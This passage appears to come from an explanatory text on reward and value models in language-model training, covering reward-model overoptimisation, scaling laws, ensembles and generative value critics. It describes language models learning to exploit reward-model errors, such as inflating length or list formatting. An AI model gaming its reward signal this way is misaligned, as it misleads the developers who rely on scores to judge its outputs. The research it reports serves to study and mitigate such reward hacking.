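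AI ensembles' good results on records therefore don't show whether they can extrapolate to weather that is new everywhere. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that two operational AI ensembles outperform IFS-ENS by a wider margin near tropical cyclones than over the whole globe, but their training data include strong cyclones. Wessel and colleagues call it an open question whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. They suggest retraining models without certain extreme events, as in the hurricane experiment, and testing them on simulated extremes that have never occurred.

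## Reward and value models for language models

Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights so that later answers score higher. The model that assigns the scores therefore changes what the language model writes. Two kinds of regression model, reward models and value models, supply the scores.

A reward model maps a prompt and a finished answer to a score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer people preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that people prefer the first is usually modeled as 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so a one-point lead gives a probability of 73%. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

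A value model takes a prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts the average score the finished answer will get if the same language model completes it. For a maths problem scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, this average is the probability of success. Training usually minimises the squared error against final scores, so the value model estimates the conditional mean. The conditional mean was misleading in the valve example, but it is the quantity needed to train the language model.

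In their standard form, both are deterministic models that map text directly to one number.

### How selecting high scores causes the shift

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every ordinary answer. This error is easy to miss in a random test set, but the chance that the selected answer has the flaw is about 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

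A type of answer that has probability P before selection has probability at most nP afterwards, so the density ratio can't exceed n. If the reward model's training answers came from the same language model, the earlier bound U(f) ≤ κ · T(f) holds with κ = n, so it gets weaker as n grows.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. It repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the adjusted model can produce texts that the original would almost never have written. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift, because the optimised model defines a new distribution of answers. The landing drone also chose its own inputs, but its algorithm avoided trajectories with uncertain predictions. An algorithm that only maximises a score tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates.

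Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers have moved. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new answers. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n.

### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring the damage from overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

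The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The positive constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward rises to a peak of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β) and then falls, returning to its starting level at d = α/β. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

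| Candidates, n | KL divergence | Distance, d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, so distances are not comparable between the two methods.

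Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep raising the score with length, past the point where length helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the fall. If the true reward is also normal, with the same variance as the noise, answers that score 2 above average have a mean true reward 1 above average. That is half the apparent gain, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

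One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and the experiment doesn't capture any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

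Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model five times as large started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, though only two language model sizes were tested.

### What later measurements added

Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimization in these methods. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

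Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the language model's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final reward if α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to three adds 0.41βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

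The 2022 experiment gave no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

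σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the limit set by the data is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Increasing the KL divergence K beyond about log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the limit, so 500 times as much data increases the useful KL divergence by only about 6 units.

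Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Across data sizes from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with only about 0.5 to 0.6 for a straight line in M. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

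The theory's assumption of independent rewards is pessimistic, because it means that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, similar one. The experiment is optimistic in that the researchers used the gold scores to locate each peak, whereas a developer would need new human ratings to know when to stop.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should get low scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last method uses disagreement between the models, which would widen a prediction interval, as a penalty on the score.

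The table applies these rules, with a multiple of 0.5, to three invented answers.

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 from all five, wrongly | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because of one faulty model, while the two cautious rules rank the second higher. All three rules rank the third answer highest because the error can't be detected from the scores.

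Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in some tests, flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 70 to 75% with noisy ones.

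Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Combining them with a small penalty on the KL divergence stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which kept the language model close to its starting point and removed much of the gain. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five made little difference.

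### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model on real preference data. The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the answers away from the training data.

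Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. On the Reddit task, a larger reward model was used to compare selected summaries with those of the unoptimised language model. The selected summary won in 85.3% of cases when selection used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when it used one whose members differed in pretraining.

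However, Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that the ensembles didn't prevent. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed the numbers from them. In each case, the ensemble's members gave higher scores to outputs with the same habit.

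The language model seems to move to regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. The weather ensemble trained without strong hurricanes failed similarly, but training against an ensemble also pushes the language model toward such regions, because the combined score is highest there. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the language model that is best for the biased average reward.

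Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging models can reduce error variance. If the errors of J models have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the mean error has variance σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J), the same as for J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.55, four models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8.

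In Afrin and Shihab's audit of real reward models, an ensemble of four members was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This may be an underestimate, because they measured errors against another learned model, and they show that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that all members share.

Because the members agree on a shared error, detecting it takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or a check of the final answer.

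Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on school maths, where the correct answers are known. On 120 problems, a five-model average picked a correct answer from 32 candidates 10% of the time, although 37% of the problems had a correct candidate. In paired comparisons, using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. More elaborate rules, including the lowest score and the variance penalty that did well for Coste and colleagues, did not clearly beat the plain mean. The language model solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

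An ensemble needs less computation if its members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found less over-optimisation than with a single output. But outputs that share a network probably share many of its errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest.

### A value model that reasons in text

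A value model can locate the mistake in a long answer. A language model may write thousands of words to solve a maths problem and then get a single score, and popular training methods such as GRPO give every word in the answer the same credit or blame. For example, a value model might estimate a 0.6 chance of success before a faulty step and 0.1 after it, and the final answer is wrong and scores 0. If the feedback for each step is the final score minus the value just before the step, the faulty step gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and the next one gets −0.1.

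When a value model is used this way, its errors add noise to the feedback but don't change which answers earn the highest final score on average. The language model therefore gains little by exploiting them, whereas it can gain by exploiting errors in a reward model. Training the language model still shifts the value model's inputs. It also causes a conditional shift, because a better language model is more likely to complete the same unfinished answer successfully.

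Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, began by testing direct value models, which output a value estimate in a single pass through the network. Increasing the models' size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters hardly reduced their error, and results varied sharply between random seeds. They cite theory suggesting that some value functions need more computation steps than a fixed-depth network can perform in one pass.

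Their alternative, a generative critic, is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an estimate:

1. The prompt contains the problem, the unfinished solution, the size of the language model that wrote it, and that model's average success rate.
2. The critic discusses the difficulty of the problem and looks for progress and errors, in about 300 tokens (word pieces) on average.
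3. It ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.

The critic first learns to imitate examples of reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 − (r − v)² for each estimate v, where r is the final score of 0 or 1. The average reward is highest when v is the probability of success, so the critic has the same target as a direct value model. During the main training, the critic keeps learning alongside the language model it assesses.

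### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues trained both kinds of value model on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, and tested them on unfinished solutions to new problems. They estimated each solution's true value by having the language model complete it many times (16 for the familiar problems) and averaging the scores.

| Test problems | Shift from training, as rated by the researchers | Mean squared error, direct model | Mean squared error, generative critic | Reduction |
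|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Math500, easier maths | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME24, a hard maths competition | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's advantage was modest on familiar mathematics and much larger elsewhere. The direct model's error doesn't grow steadily with the shift, and it was lower on AIME24 than on familiar problems. This may be because the language model fails most AIME problems, so nearly all the true values are close to zero and easy to predict. The researchers don't compare either model with a constant guess on these three sets. The test covers new problems, not solutions from a language model that has changed during training, so it is indirect evidence about the shift that training causes.

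The generative critic's gain must come from a distinguishing feature such as its written reasoning or the information in its prompt. Unlike generative weather ensembles, it doesn't sample possible outcomes. Doing so would add nothing, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and the probability of success already describes the whole distribution.

Without the GPT-5 examples, the generative critic's error on familiar problems was 0.056 instead of 0.051, so imitating GPT-5 explains little of its advantage over the direct model, whose error was 0.067. Removing the information about the language model raised the critic's error to 0.058, closing nearly half of the gap. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when prompted to do the task without further training. Larger generative critics did better, while larger direct models did not, which fits the theory that the reasoning supplies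 missing computation. But no test had a critic with the same prompt and training write only the number, so the contribution of the reasoning hasn't been measured.

### Better training at about twice the cost

The critic's better estimates led to a small improvement in the language model. After 200 training steps, its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for training with a direct value model. Two further runs with the direct model reached 51.2% and 50.9%. Shan and colleagues report only one run with the generative critic, so its lead of about one point is tentative. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23.

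The critic needs a lot of computation because it writes about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of the solution. Each training step takes about 2.1 times as much computation as with a direct value model, and the whole run, including preparation, takes about 4.5 times as much as GRPO. Assessing the solution in longer stretches would take less computation but give less detailed feedback. Shan and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because the critic needs fewer steps and keeps improving after other methods level off. However, they compared the methods at an equal number of steps, not at equal computation.
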